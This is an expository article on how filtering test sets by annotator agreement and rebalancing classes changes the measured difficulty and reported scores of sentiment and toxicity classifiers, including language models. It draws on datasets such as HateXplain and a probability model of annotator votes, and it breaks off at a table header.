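# Agreement filtering and label rebalancing in sentiment and toxicity test sets: effects on difficulty, annotator bias and reported scores

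## How sentiment and toxicity test sets are labelled and scored

Sentiment classification and toxicity detection are standard tasks in natural language processing. A sentiment classifier assigns a short text, often a social media post, to a class such as positive, negative or neutral. A toxicity detector sorts posts into toxic and non-toxic. Market researchers and political scientists use sentiment classifiers to follow opinion on a product or a candidate, and platforms use toxicity detectors to flag posts for moderators. For years, small classifiers trained for a single task did this work. General-purpose language models now do it from a written instruction, without training examples.

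Researchers evaluate a sentiment or toxicity classifier on a test set, a collection of posts that people called annotators have already labelled. The score measures how closely the classifier's output matches those labels. Some builders of test sets keep only the posts on which the annotators agreed. Many also even out the class sizes, because toxic posts are rare in ordinary traffic. Both steps can change a classifier's score without any change to the classifier.

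Test sets differ in the classes they use. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (Nakov, Ritter and colleagues, 2016) describes a sentiment contest whose earlier editions used two or three classes. The 2016 edition added a five-point scale from highly negative to highly positive. For toxicity, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make you leave a discussion". *ToxiFrench* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader definition, which covers anything that can cause distress or make people feel unwelcome or unsafe. The related labels "offensive", "abusive" and "hateful" are not clearly separated, and a model that does well under one definition may do worse under another.

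### One post, from collection to answer key

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, built a set of English tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. One tweet, lightly reworded to keep its writer anonymous, reads "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)".

The builders collected tweets from January to November 2020 that matched a set of hashtags and keywords, and drew 400,000 of them at random. They then ran five classifiers over the tweets and used the predictions to choose 3,900 per topic for labelling. Five native English speakers from the US marked each tweet as offensive or not offensive. Three marked the Fox News tweet "not offensive" and two marked it "offensive". Its majority label is therefore "not offensive", and a model that flags it as offensive is scored as wrong. A tweet with a split like this is a contested post. All five annotators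 gave "Stand for something or else fall for anything" the same label, so it is a unanimous post.

Dataset builders differ in how they choose posts and settle disagreements between annotators. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive language and found that builders used keywords to find posts for 73 of them. Few builders sampled posts at random, without keywords or classifiers, so that the classes appear at their natural rates. They settled disagreements by simple majority in 48 datasets, by bringing in extra annotators in 27, and by holding meetings in eight.

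Dataset builders can also keep the distribution of annotators' votes, called a soft label, instead of a single label. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) compares two toxicity datasets that differ in this way. If four of five annotators call a post offensive, the Jigsaw dataset records a toxicity of 0.8. HateXplain has three annotators per post and records only the label with the most votes.

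### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of posts to which two annotators gave the same label. It is easy to read and easy to misread, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Chance-corrected measures take that part out:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Chance agreement is estimated from how often each annotator uses each label. In the Nepali sentiment benchmark from *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026), one annotator labelled 29.5% of sentences neutral and the other 45.0%, so by chance both would choose neutral for about 13% of sentences (0.295 × 0.450). Adding up the equivalent figures for all five classes gives a chance agreement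 of about 0.29. Observed agreement was 0.495, which gives a kappa of 0.289.

(The gap between 29.5% and 45.0% is also a plain case of annotator bias, a systematic tendency in how a person labels, as distinct from random slips.)

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more labels per post by averaging over pairs of annotators. It assumes a new random draw of annotators for each post, as Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) note in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*. Zhang and colleagues report it for three people who labelled every post, which, strictly speaking, violates that assumption.

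Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. It can be calculated when some labels are missing, and it can give smaller disagreements less weight. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, prefer a version that gives a disagreement between positive and negative four times the weight of one between positive and neutral.

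This weighting can change the agreement score a lot. On the five-point Nepali labels that gave a kappa of 0.289, alpha is 0.625, because 95.6% of the label pairs are at most one step apart. Raw agreement can also make annotators look more consistent than they are. Mozetič and colleagues report higher raw agreement on tweets about stocks (75%) than on general English tweets (67.5%), but lower alpha (0.44 against 0.61). About two thirds of the stock tweets are neutral, so annotators can easily agree on them by chance.

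Researchers have not settled on a minimum acceptable level of annotator agreement. Krippendorff wanted at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions, while Mozetič and colleagues propose 0.4 as a rule of thumb for sentiment. Klie and colleagues consider all such cut-offs arbitrary. Kappa and alpha describe agreement across a whole set of labels, so a test-set builder who wants to drop individual posts has to look at the votes on each one.

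### Scoring a model against the key

Zhang and colleagues labelled 766 posts from Reddit communities about AI, found 112 of them toxic, and compared eight language models with the human labels. The best overall was GPT-5.4-mini. Its published scores are rounded, but they fit the following counts to within a post or two:

| | Toxic in the answer key | Not toxic in the answer key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
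| Model flags the post | 88 | 32 | 120 |
| Model passes the post | 24 | 622 | 646 |
| Total | 112 | 654 | 766 |

Nearly all the usual metrics come from these four cells.

- **Prevalence** is the share of posts in the class of interest: 112 of 766, or 14.6%.
- **Recall** is the share of toxic posts that the model flags: 88 of 112, or 0.79.
- **False positive rate** is the share of clean posts that it flags wrongly: 32 of 654, or about 0.05.
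- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that are toxic according to the key: 88 of 120, or 0.73.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all posts that it gets right: 710 of 766, or 0.93.

Accuracy overstates performance on this sample because 85% of the posts are clean, so a program that never flagged anything would score 0.85. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on kappa, treating the model as a second annotator (0.72), and on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts, but half of the posts it flagged were clean, and its F1 was 0.67, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4-mini.

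Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes. GPT-5.4-mini has an F1 of 0.76 on toxic posts and 0.96 on clean ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.86. But Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that some papers use "macro F1" to mean the harmonic mean of average precision-per-class and average recall-per-class, and that the two scores can differ by as much as 0.5. The main SemEval sentiment score is a third variant. It averages F1 over the positive and negative classes only, so neutral tweets affect it only when they are misclassified as positive or negative.

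Many detectors output a number between 0 and 1, and the user picks the threshold above which a post counts as toxic. Two metrics summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds. ROC AUC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post gets a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one, so random scoring gives 0.5. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A random ranking gives about the prevalence of toxic posts, which would be 0.146 on the Reddit sample. Several of these metrics change when the class shares change, even if the model performs the same on toxic posts and on clean posts.

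### Filtering by agreement

An agreement filter keeps a post in the test set only if enough of its annotators chose the same label. How many posts it removes depends on the number of classes. With two classes and five annotators, at least three always agree, so the filter removes posts only if it requires four or five matching votes. With more classes, a post can lack a majority label. Earlier SemEval sentiment sets dropped tweets without one, which made up about half of the total. *NEPSEE* has two annotators and keeps a sentence if both gave it the same polarity, even if they differed on intensity.

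Few papers report discarding items on which annotators disagree. Wang and colleagues counted nine datasets out of 135 that discard such posts, and Klie and colleagues found 29 among roughly 300 papers with human annotation. The true figure may well be higher, since 46% of the labelling projects in Klie and colleagues' survey did not clearly report how they combined several labels into one.

Filtering annotators differs from filtering posts. Leonardelli and colleagues gave annotators some tweets with known answers and discarded all labels from anyone who got fewer than 70% of them right. This removes careless annotators but keeps contested posts, apart from a few tweets left with fewer than five labels. The distinction is less clear when builders judge annotators by how much they disagree with the others. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three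 such methods on two datasets with known spammers and found that the methods often removed people who sincerely disagreed. With every method, removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average label away from the genuine annotators' average. The spammers who stood out mostly repeated one answer, which can look like agreement.

Test set builders filter by agreement because a split vote may mean that the label is wrong. Let the vote share p be the proportion of a whole annotator population that would give a post a certain label. If p is 0.4 for "offensive", most people would not call the post offensive, yet a majority of five annotators drawn at random will label it offensive about 32% of the time. A model that outputs the population's majority label is then marked wrong. Baral and colleagues add that a high score against one person's labels may show only that the model's outputs match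 that person's judgements, so they kept what two people independently chose.

This is a real problem, but a split vote can have other causes. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, had its annotators review their disagreements. Some were mistakes. In many others the annotators accepted that both answers were correct, and most of the rest came from different but valid readings of the comment. Klie and colleagues advise dataset builders to find out why annotators disagree, and to improve the guidelines where they can, before filtering anything.

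### Rebalancing the classes

Rebalancing means changing the share of each class in a test set by dropping posts, repeating them or collecting more of one kind. Nakov and colleagues found their tweets heavily skewed towards neutral, so they removed those without any word from a sentiment lexicon. Collecting for balance does not guarantee it. Leonardelli and colleagues picked equal numbers of tweets that their classifiers predicted to be offensive and non-offensive, but annotators marked only 31% of the labelled tweets as offensive.

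People also rebalance training data, but that changes the model itself, while rebalancing a test set changes only the measurement. In *ToxiFrench*, only the test set is balanced, with half of its 1,388 comments toxic, compared with 4% of the 52,274 training comments. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of posts written to provoke anger on Japanese X, warns that random sampling yields too few positive examples to train a reliable classifier. That concern does not automatically apply to testing one.

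A separate argument for balancing test sets is that a random sample contains too few toxic comments to measure recall precisely. At 4% prevalence, 1,388 random comments would include about 56 toxic ones. A recall of 0.80 measured on 56 comments has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±10 percentage points, too wide to separate most competing models. On the 694 toxic comments in the balanced set, the margin is about ±3 points. Finding 694 by random sampling would mean labelling more than 17,000 comments. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) gives a similar reason for searching out abusive posts, which is that a random sample would be mostly benign.

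A test-set builder can have good reasons to filter by agreement or rebalance labels and still end up with a score that is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 reaches a three-class macro-F1 of 0.896 on the Nepali sentences that annotators agreed on, and Baral and colleagues acknowledge that scores on all the sentences would be lower. It is unclear how much of a score like this reflects the model and how much reflects the selection of examples.

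## Which posts an agreement filter removes

Whether a post passes an agreement filter depends partly on the post and partly on who happened to label it. A simple probability model shows how much of the outcome is due to chance.

### A model of the vote

Take a task with two classes, and let p be a post's vote share for "toxic". If a builder draws n annotators at random, all of them answer "toxic" with probability p^n, and all of them answer "not toxic" with probability (1 − p)^n. Under a rule that keeps only unanimous posts, then,

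chance of survival = p^n + (1 − p)^n

The table shows this chance for three and five votes, and the chance under a looser rule that accepts four matching votes out of five.

| Vote share p | 3 of 3 agree | 5 of 5 agree | At least 4 of 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 9% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 17% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 33% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 98% |

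A post that splits the population evenly has a one in four chance of passing a filter that requires three matching votes. A four-of-five rule uses two more votes per post but passes even more of these posts (38%). Stricter rules can remove fairly clear posts. If 95% of people agree about a post, a rule that requires five matching votes will still remove it 23% of the time.

The filter makes the answer key more accurate, meaning that its labels more often match what most of the population would choose. At p = 0.7, the majority vote of three annotators is the population's minority label 22% of the time. Among posts on which all three annotators agree, this falls to 7%, and among posts on which five annotators all agree, it falls to about 1%.

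Leonardelli and colleagues had five people label each of 10,753 tweets, and all five agreed on 4,535 of them (42%). If only three of the five, picked at random, had voted, a tweet with one dissenter would have had a 40% chance of looking unanimous, and a tweet that split three to two would have had a 10% chance. A filter that kept only tweets with three matching votes would therefore have kept about 6,100, and the full five disagreed on roughly a quarter of those.

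This also happens in other tasks. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) collected new labels for pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The new annotators disagreed on some of the pairs that the original annotators had labelled unanimously.

In the model, annotators are independent random draws from the relevant population. If a builder recruits people with similar views, they will agree on many posts that a wider public would disagree about, and the filter will keep more of those posts than the table shows.

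### How much the filters discard

Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment Analysis*, examined what builders of Twitter sentiment sets had discarded. The Obama-McCain Debate set, one of the earliest, was released with every annotator's vote, but most later studies drop the tweets on which fewer than two thirds of the votes agree. Another set, STS-Gold, includes only tweets with a unanimous label.

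Kenyon-Dean and colleagues then built the McGill Twitter set without removing tweets on which annotators disagreed. They collected English tweets from North American time zones, mostly using keywords about food, sport, media and consumer technology, and left out tweets with links or images. Five paid annotators labelled each tweet as objective (no sentiment), positive, negative or complicated. Annotators had to answer eight of ten test questions correctly to take part, and then stay above 80% on hidden test questions.

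For toxicity, *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) used a word list to find posts on Twitter and on Gab, a lightly moderated social network. It kept 253 of the 621 annotators from a pilot and had three of them label each post as hateful, offensive or normal. It left a post out of its analysis only if all three chose different labels.

| Dataset | Votes per post | Rule | Posts that fail it |
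|---|---|---|---|
| Obama-McCain Debate | 3 | two thirds agree | 1,087 of 3,238 (33.6%) |
| STS-Gold | 3 | all agree | 794 of 3,000 (26.5%) |
| HateXplain | 3 | two agree | 919 of 20,148 (4.6%) |
| McGill | 5 | three agree | 553 of 7,026 (7.9%) |
| McGill | 5 | four agree | 2,521 of 7,026 (35.9%) |
| McGill | 5 | all agree | 4,611 of 7,026 (65.6%) |
| Leonardelli and colleagues | 5 | four agree | 3,062 of 10,753 (28.5%) |
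| Leonardelli and colleagues | 5 | all agree | 6,218 of 10,753 (57.8%) |

The first three rows cover posts that researchers discarded, and the others cover posts that a filter would have removed. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues write that filtering the McGill tweets would remove 8% of them if the rule required three matching votes and 34% if it required four, but their counts put the four-vote figure at 36%. A unanimity rule would remove nearly two thirds of the set.

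These rates don't carry over from one dataset to another. If the McGill tweets had received three votes each, the STS-Gold rule would have removed about half of them, roughly twice the share it removed from STS-Gold. The two sets differ in their tweets, labels and annotators, and the discard rate depends on all three.

Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets are also harder than ordinary ones, because two-thirds of them were tweets on which the team's five classifiers disagreed. The classifiers agreed on about 92% of the 400,000 tweets collected, but only a third of the sample came from that group. When the team projected the annotators' votes back onto the whole pool, about 31% of tweets failed the unanimity rule and 12% split three to two. They also collected five new votes on each of 1,173 tweets from OffensEval 2020, a contest in detecting offensive language, where the figures were 24% and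 10%. For tweets like these, requiring five unanimous votes would probably remove a quarter to a third of the sample.

### Which classes lose the most

In the McGill set, an agreement filter removes a larger share of the tweets with sentiment than of the objective ones. Objective tweets make up 50% of the tweets on which three of the five annotators agreed, 63% of those on which four agreed and 78% of those on which all five agreed. People find it easier to agree that a tweet has no sentiment than to agree on what the sentiment is. One tweet from someone "really missing the food my family makes" got two votes for positive, two for negative and one for objective.

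Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, counted disagreements in HateXplain by class. In the test set, annotators disagreed on 67.9% of the posts that the majority labelled offensive, 50.5% of those labelled hateful and 35.5% of those labelled normal. The next table shows class shares before and after a unanimity filter, calculated from these counts and those from the other sets.

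| Dataset and class | Share of posts with a majority label | Share of unanimous posts |
|---|---|---|
| McGill, objective | 65% | 78% |
| HateXplain test set, normal | 41% | 52% |
| HateXplain test set, offensive | 28% | 18% |
| HateXplain test set, hateful | 31% | 30% |
| Leonardelli and colleagues, offensive | 31% | 19% |
| The same, projected onto 400,000 tweets | 11% | 5% |
| OffensEval sample, offensive | 25% | 15% |

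On the projected figures, prevalence falls by more than half before anyone has deliberately rebalanced anything.

Which posts an agreement filter removes depends on the labels, as the HateXplain counts show. Of the 950 test posts on which annotators split, 405 (42.6%) had votes only for hateful and offensive. If a researcher merges those two labels into a "toxic" class, as many do, the 405 posts become unanimous. The filter then removes 278 normal posts and 267 toxic ones. Because there are fewer normal posts to begin with, the toxic share rises from 59% to 63%.

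Posts near p = 0.5 seem to end up with either majority label about equally often, so removing them takes similar numbers from both classes and therefore a larger fraction of the smaller class. Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets also fit this pattern. The three-to-two splits include 1,673 non-offensive tweets (23% of that class) and 1,389 offensive ones (41%). In most toxicity sets the toxic class is the smaller one, so it usually loses the larger fraction. A middle class, such as "offensive" in HateXplain, has a further disadvantage because it borders on two other classes.

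Filtering also changes the mix of posts within a class. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports an average disagreement score of 0.50 on posts labelled hateful and 0.13 on the rest, so a filter would remove hateful posts first. But among the hateful posts, annotators agreed more on those that named a social group. A filter would therefore keep more of the hate speech that names its target than of the hate speech that only implies it.

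Posts that express mixed feelings tend to drop out of sentiment sets in a similar way. In *NaijaSenti* (2022), a collection of tweets in Nigerian languages, agreement was lowest on the mixed class. The builders used the ordinary label when two annotators chose it and the third chose "mixed". Giving annotators a label for difficult tweets doesn't solve the problem, because they disagree about when to use it. Only 62 of the 7,026 McGill tweets got a majority for "complicated", and annotators were unanimous on only one of them. The STS-Gold annotators unanimously put four tweets in the category for hard cases and disagreed on 794.

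### Are the removed posts errors?

The stated reason for filtering STS-Gold was to avoid noisy data. This is a good reason if most of the removed posts have wrong labels, but if they are just hard to judge, removing them makes the test easier without making it more accurate.

Annotators can disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) lists vague instructions, texts that need more context, and differences between annotators. A post containing a reclaimed slur, for example, needs context because a reader has to know who wrote it to decide whether it is hateful.

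Leonardelli and colleagues tested whether the labels on contested tweets contain any information. They trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, on 900 tweets on which annotators had split three to two, half of them labelled offensive. It reached an F1 of 0.639. When they replaced the labels with random ones and trained it again, F1 fell to 0.505, about what guessing would get on balanced data.

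So the majority labels on contested tweets are clearly better than random labels, but many of them could still be wrong, because a model can learn something even from labels with many errors. The contested tweets also weren't very useful for training, since the same model scored 0.667 when trained only on an older, general dataset of abusive tweets.

Some tweets must divide annotators far more than others do, although these could include tweets that people misread because the wording is confusing. All five annotators agreed on 42% of tweets. If every tweet had a clear answer and annotators made mistakes at the same rate on all of them, that error rate would have to be about 16%. The chance of a three-to-two split is 10p²(1 − p)², where p is the error rate, so about 18% of tweets would split this way. The actual figure is 28%. The relative gap is larger in the projection onto 400,000 tweets,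 with about 5% expected and 12% found.

Leonardelli and colleagues read the tweets on which annotators had split three to two and found that many needed context, such as one about throwing "this clowns bike off the bridge". Others expressed anger without a target ("Enough of this crap!"), and many were rhetorical questions. They concluded that the disagreements came mostly from different interpretations of the tweets, not from carelessness.

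Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, did this more systematically. A trained linguist went through 2,574 contested tweets from the same dataset and gave each a most likely cause of disagreement:

- subjectivity, such as different reactions to swearing, threats or politics: 1,699 tweets (66%)
- ambiguity, such as sarcasm or metaphor: 503 (20%)
- missing information: 360 (14%)
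- sloppy annotation: 12 (0.5%)

The last figure is strikingly low, but it may understate the problem. The dataset's builders had already discarded work by unreliable annotators. A slip is also recognisable only when the right answer is obvious, as when someone marked a tweet about "art across the world" as offensive. If an annotator clicked the wrong button on "U r going to jail", the linguist would probably have attributed the disagreement to differing sensitivity to threats. A second linguist who checked 200 of the tweets agreed only moderately with the first (kappa 0.59). *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, points out that the scheme infers personal bias from the text of the tweet without using any information about the annotators.

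HateXplain gives more direct evidence of what annotators were responding to, because they also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues took the posts that annotators had split between hateful and offensive and measured how much each pair's highlights overlapped. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words both people highlighted divided by the number that at least one of them highlighted. It averaged 0.586 among pairs who had chosen different labels and 0.568 among pairs who had chosen the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

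Muhumuza and colleagues argue that inattentive annotators would have highlighted different words, so the annotators who disagreed probably saw the same evidence but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. I would trust this argument more if the highlights had been collected along with the votes.

 

Once a post had a majority label of hateful or offensive, Mathew and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the words that could justify that label. They could not always reach the people who had voted. Someone who had voted "offensive" may therefore have highlighted reasons for "hateful". Slurs are also obvious words to highlight, however carefully a person reads. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the highlighted words and 0.42 for the labels, so people agreed only slightly more on the words than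 on the labels.

**Evidence of real errors.** The number of wrong labels found in a test set depends on what counts as wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 1,310 suspicious labels among 25,000 IMDB film reviews, and had five people check each one. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five supported it, which gave 725 errors, or 2.9% of the set. Most of these were contested reviews. The checkers reached no majority on 552 and clearly preferred the other label on only 173, or 0.7% of the set.

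Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report much higher rates in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*. They relabelled 76 contested HateXplain tweets using other posts by the same user and the United Nations definition of hate speech, and judged 37 of the original labels (48.7%) to be wrong. They judged 23.3% of the labels on 120 SemEval sentiment tweets to be wrong. These rates show how much context and definitions matter, but the original annotators had neither the extra posts nor the UN definition. The three relabellers also disagreed a fair amount on the HateXplain tweets (alpha 0.52) before reaching a consensus through discussion.

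A small German check probably comes closest to separating errors from hard cases. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), four people who knew the guidelines relabelled 91 newspaper comments. Each disagreed with the answer key on 16 to 26 comments, but all four rejected the key's label on only five. They marked between 18 and 45 comments as impossible to judge properly without more context.

Annotator quality also varies a lot between datasets. Mozetič and colleagues had some annotators label the same tweets twice. In all 13 languages, annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other, which suggests real differences between them. But even self-agreement was low in the Albanian and Spanish sets, so the disagreement there probably reflects poor work.

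Obvious slips seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement in datasets with good quality control. It is much harder to say how many of the remaining labels are wrong, because that depends on whose reading and which definition counts as correct.

### What three votes cannot distinguish

Two imaginary test sets each have two classes and three votes per post. In the first, every post has a clear answer, but annotators choose the wrong class 10% of the time. In the second, annotators never make mistakes, but 36% of the posts divide the population evenly. Both sets will have unanimous votes on 73% of posts and two-to-one splits on 27%.

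A unanimity filter removes different kinds of posts from the two sets. In the set with slips, it removes clear posts, nearly all of which would have had the right majority label anyway. In the set with divided posts, it removes 27 of every 36 posts that divide people and keeps the other nine because their annotators happened to agree, so about one in eight of the remaining posts still divides people. The builder cannot tell from the split rate which of these has happened.

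Five votes per post would help distinguish the two sets, because three-to-two splits would occur on about 8% of posts in the set with slips and about 23% in the set with divided posts. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues recommend at least five votes for a similar reason, and think more may be needed.

More votes give a better estimate of p but do not show why people disagree. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a two-to-one split in HateXplain could come from one person misreading the post, and that without information about the annotators they cannot trace differences in judgement to people's backgrounds. Finding the cause takes a different kind of data, such as that in *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about inference between sentences. Its annotators explained their labels in a first round and judged in a second whether the labels and explanations were valid. A label that its own annotator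 later rejects may well be an error, while one the annotator still accepts is more likely to reflect a genuine difference of opinion.

Repeated judgements by the same people also allow researchers to separate the effects of item difficulty, annotator strictness or leniency, and random noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) does this with a statistical model. In its case study, most of the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators and consistent patterns in who agreed with whom, all of which an agreement filter would have treated as noise.

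## How test scores change with annotator agreement

How much an agreement filter raises a model's score depends on how many posts it removes and how much worse the model does on them. For accuracy, the relation is exact:

rise in accuracy = share of posts removed × (accuracy on kept posts − accuracy on removed posts)

Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT on HateXplain's majority labels and tested it on held-out posts. Its three-class accuracy was 80.1% on unanimous posts, 57.9% on contested ones and 69.1% overall. About half of the test posts are contested, so removing them would raise the reported accuracy from 69% to 80% without any change in the model's answers.

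### Older classifiers

Most published scores by agreement level come from systems of BERT's generation (2018) or earlier. Three sets of results use five votes per post, so they can be compared.

| System and data | Metric | Five of five agree | Four of five agree | Three of five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, McGill sentiment tweets | macro-F1 | 0.803 | 0.680 | 0.533 |
| BERT, offensive tweets from Leonardelli and colleagues | F1 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
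| 81 entries to OffensEval 2020, average | F1 | 0.915 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple statistical model, on each tweet's words and word pairs, word embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and sentiment lexicon scores. Its macro-F1 on tweets of all three agreement levels was 0.669, so a unanimity filter would have added 13 points. The classifier did worse on tweets with a three-vote majority when they trained it only on such tweets (0.491) than when they trained it on everything, so a shortage of contested tweets in the training data does not explain the gap.

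The class mix doesn't explain the higher macro-F1 on unanimously labelled tweets either. These tweets are mostly objective, so positive and negative tweets are rarer among them, which should make a high macro-F1 harder to reach.

These scores leave out the 615 tweets, fewer than 9% of the total, that had no majority label or a majority for "complicated". Leaving them out made the task look noticeably easier. When Kenyon-Dean and colleagues put them back as a fourth class in a second experiment, macro-F1 fell from 0.669 to 0.512. Much of that fall came from averaging in the new class, where F1 was only 0.163. But the average over the three ordinary classes also fell, to 0.629, partly because the classifier now had an extra way to be wrong.

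Leonardelli and colleagues controlled the class mix by using equal numbers of offensive and non-offensive tweets. They trained BERT on 1,800 tweets on which at least four annotators had agreed. On tweets where the annotators split three to two, BERT scored 0.574, which is not much better than guessing.

They also rescored the entries to OffensEval 2020, leaving out four weak ones. Most entries had scored above 0.90 in the contest, well above the 0.75 or so that BERT reached on the balanced tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the contest's test data, in which about three quarters of the tweets were unanimous. A rough calculation supports them. Weighting the three scores in the table by the number of tweets at each level gives about 0.88. With the mix of agreement levels in Leonardelli and colleagues' own dataset, the same entries would average about 0.81.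 (F1 does not average exactly across groups, so these figures are approximate.)

A filter therefore adds less to the score when few posts are contested. On the OffensEval sample, a unanimity rule would add only about four points, even though the systems do far worse on the contested tweets.

### Language models

*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on all 10,753 tweets in Leonardelli and colleagues' dataset. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model received a definition of offensive language but no labelled examples, and had to say whether each tweet was offensive, yes or no.

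GPT-4o was the most accurate overall. The next table gives its published accuracy and F1, along with the recall and false positive rate calculated from those scores and the class counts. The last two columns show what a program would score by giving the same answer to every tweet.

| Annotators who agree | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy if always "not offensive" | F1 if always "offensive" |
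|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 94.0% | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 80.9% | 0.32 |
| Four of five | 80.7% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 64.7% | 0.52 |
| Three of five | 59.9% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 0.62 |
| All tweets | 80.4% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 68.7% | 0.48 |

Keeping only the tweets with unanimous labels would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 80% to 94% and its F1 from 0.70 to 0.85. Requiring four of five annotators to agree would give about 89% and 0.79. Part of the rise in accuracy comes from the larger share of non-offensive tweets among the unanimous ones, but recall and false positive rate don't depend on the class mix, and both get much worse as agreement falls.

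The other models show the same pattern. The six closed models averaged 88% accuracy on unanimous tweets, 72% on those with one dissenter and 57% on those where the annotators split three to two. The six open models were one to three points lower at each level.

F1 is a poor guide to performance on the three-to-two tweets. The key labels nearly half of them offensive, so a model can raise its F1 by flagging more tweets, even if it gets fewer right. A program that called all of them offensive would get 0.62, more than GPT-4o's 0.57. The older GPT-4 had the best F1, 0.65. It flagged about 76% of the tweets and classified 57% of the tweets correctly. GPT-4o flagged about 48% and classified 60% correctly, but its F1 was the lowest of the 12.

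The same problem affects a breakdown by type of language. Lu and colleagues tested four of the models on contested tweets and report an average F1 of 84% for tweets with swearing, 62% for rhetorical questions and 55% for sarcasm. They conclude that explicit markers such as swear words make tweets easier to classify. But 71% of the tweets with swearing are labelled offensive, so flagging every one would already give an F1 of 83%. Doing the same would give 51% for rhetorical questions and 47% for sarcasm. The models beat this baseline by about 11 points on rhetorical questions, 8 on sarcasm and 1 on swearing.

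Lu and colleagues also found that the models tended to label ambiguous tweets as offensive. When annotators had voted three to two for "not offensive", the models matched the majority label only 46% of the time on average. This may be partly because the prompt listed profanity as offensive. Leonardelli and colleagues added profanity to their guidelines only later, when they relabelled the OffensEval tweets, so the original annotators may have used a narrower definition.

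Training on the dataset substantially improved accuracy, but much less on tweets whose annotators split three to two. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 5,400 tweets, with equal numbers from each agreement level. Its test accuracy rose from 66% to 86% on tweets with one dissenter and from 54% to 64% on three-to-two tweets. Adding labelled examples to GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy on the three-to-two tweets in the test set from 61% to at most 64%. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B had the highest accuracy on these tweets in any of the experiments, at 65%.

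### How much of the drop comes from the answer key

A model may score poorly on contested posts because its predictions are wrong, or because the labels in the answer key are partly due to chance. The vote model from the previous section can partly separate these two causes.

Suppose a share p of all annotators would label a post "toxic". The chance that five random annotators vote three to two for "toxic" is 10p³(1 − p)², and the chance that they vote three to two against is 10p²(1 − p)³. The ratio of these chances is p to 1 − p, so if a post has split three to two, its label in the key is "toxic" with probability p. A model that sees only the text can do no better than choose the label most annotators would choose, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p).

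At p = 0.6, a perfect predictor of majority opinion scores 60% on three-to-two posts. The same formula holds for two-to-one splits among three annotators. More lopsided votes make the key more reliable:

| Share of people on the majority side | Three of five agree | Four of five agree | Five of five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 93% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 98% | 99.9% |

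The limit for a whole dataset depends on how p varies from post to post, which nobody observes directly, though the vote counts give some indication. A beta distribution (a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters) closely fits the vote counts for Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets. It predicts that 42% of tweets will be unanimous and 28% will split three to two, matching the actual figures to the nearest percentage point. If p follows this curve, the limits are as follows.

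| | Five of five agree | Four of five agree | Three of five agree |
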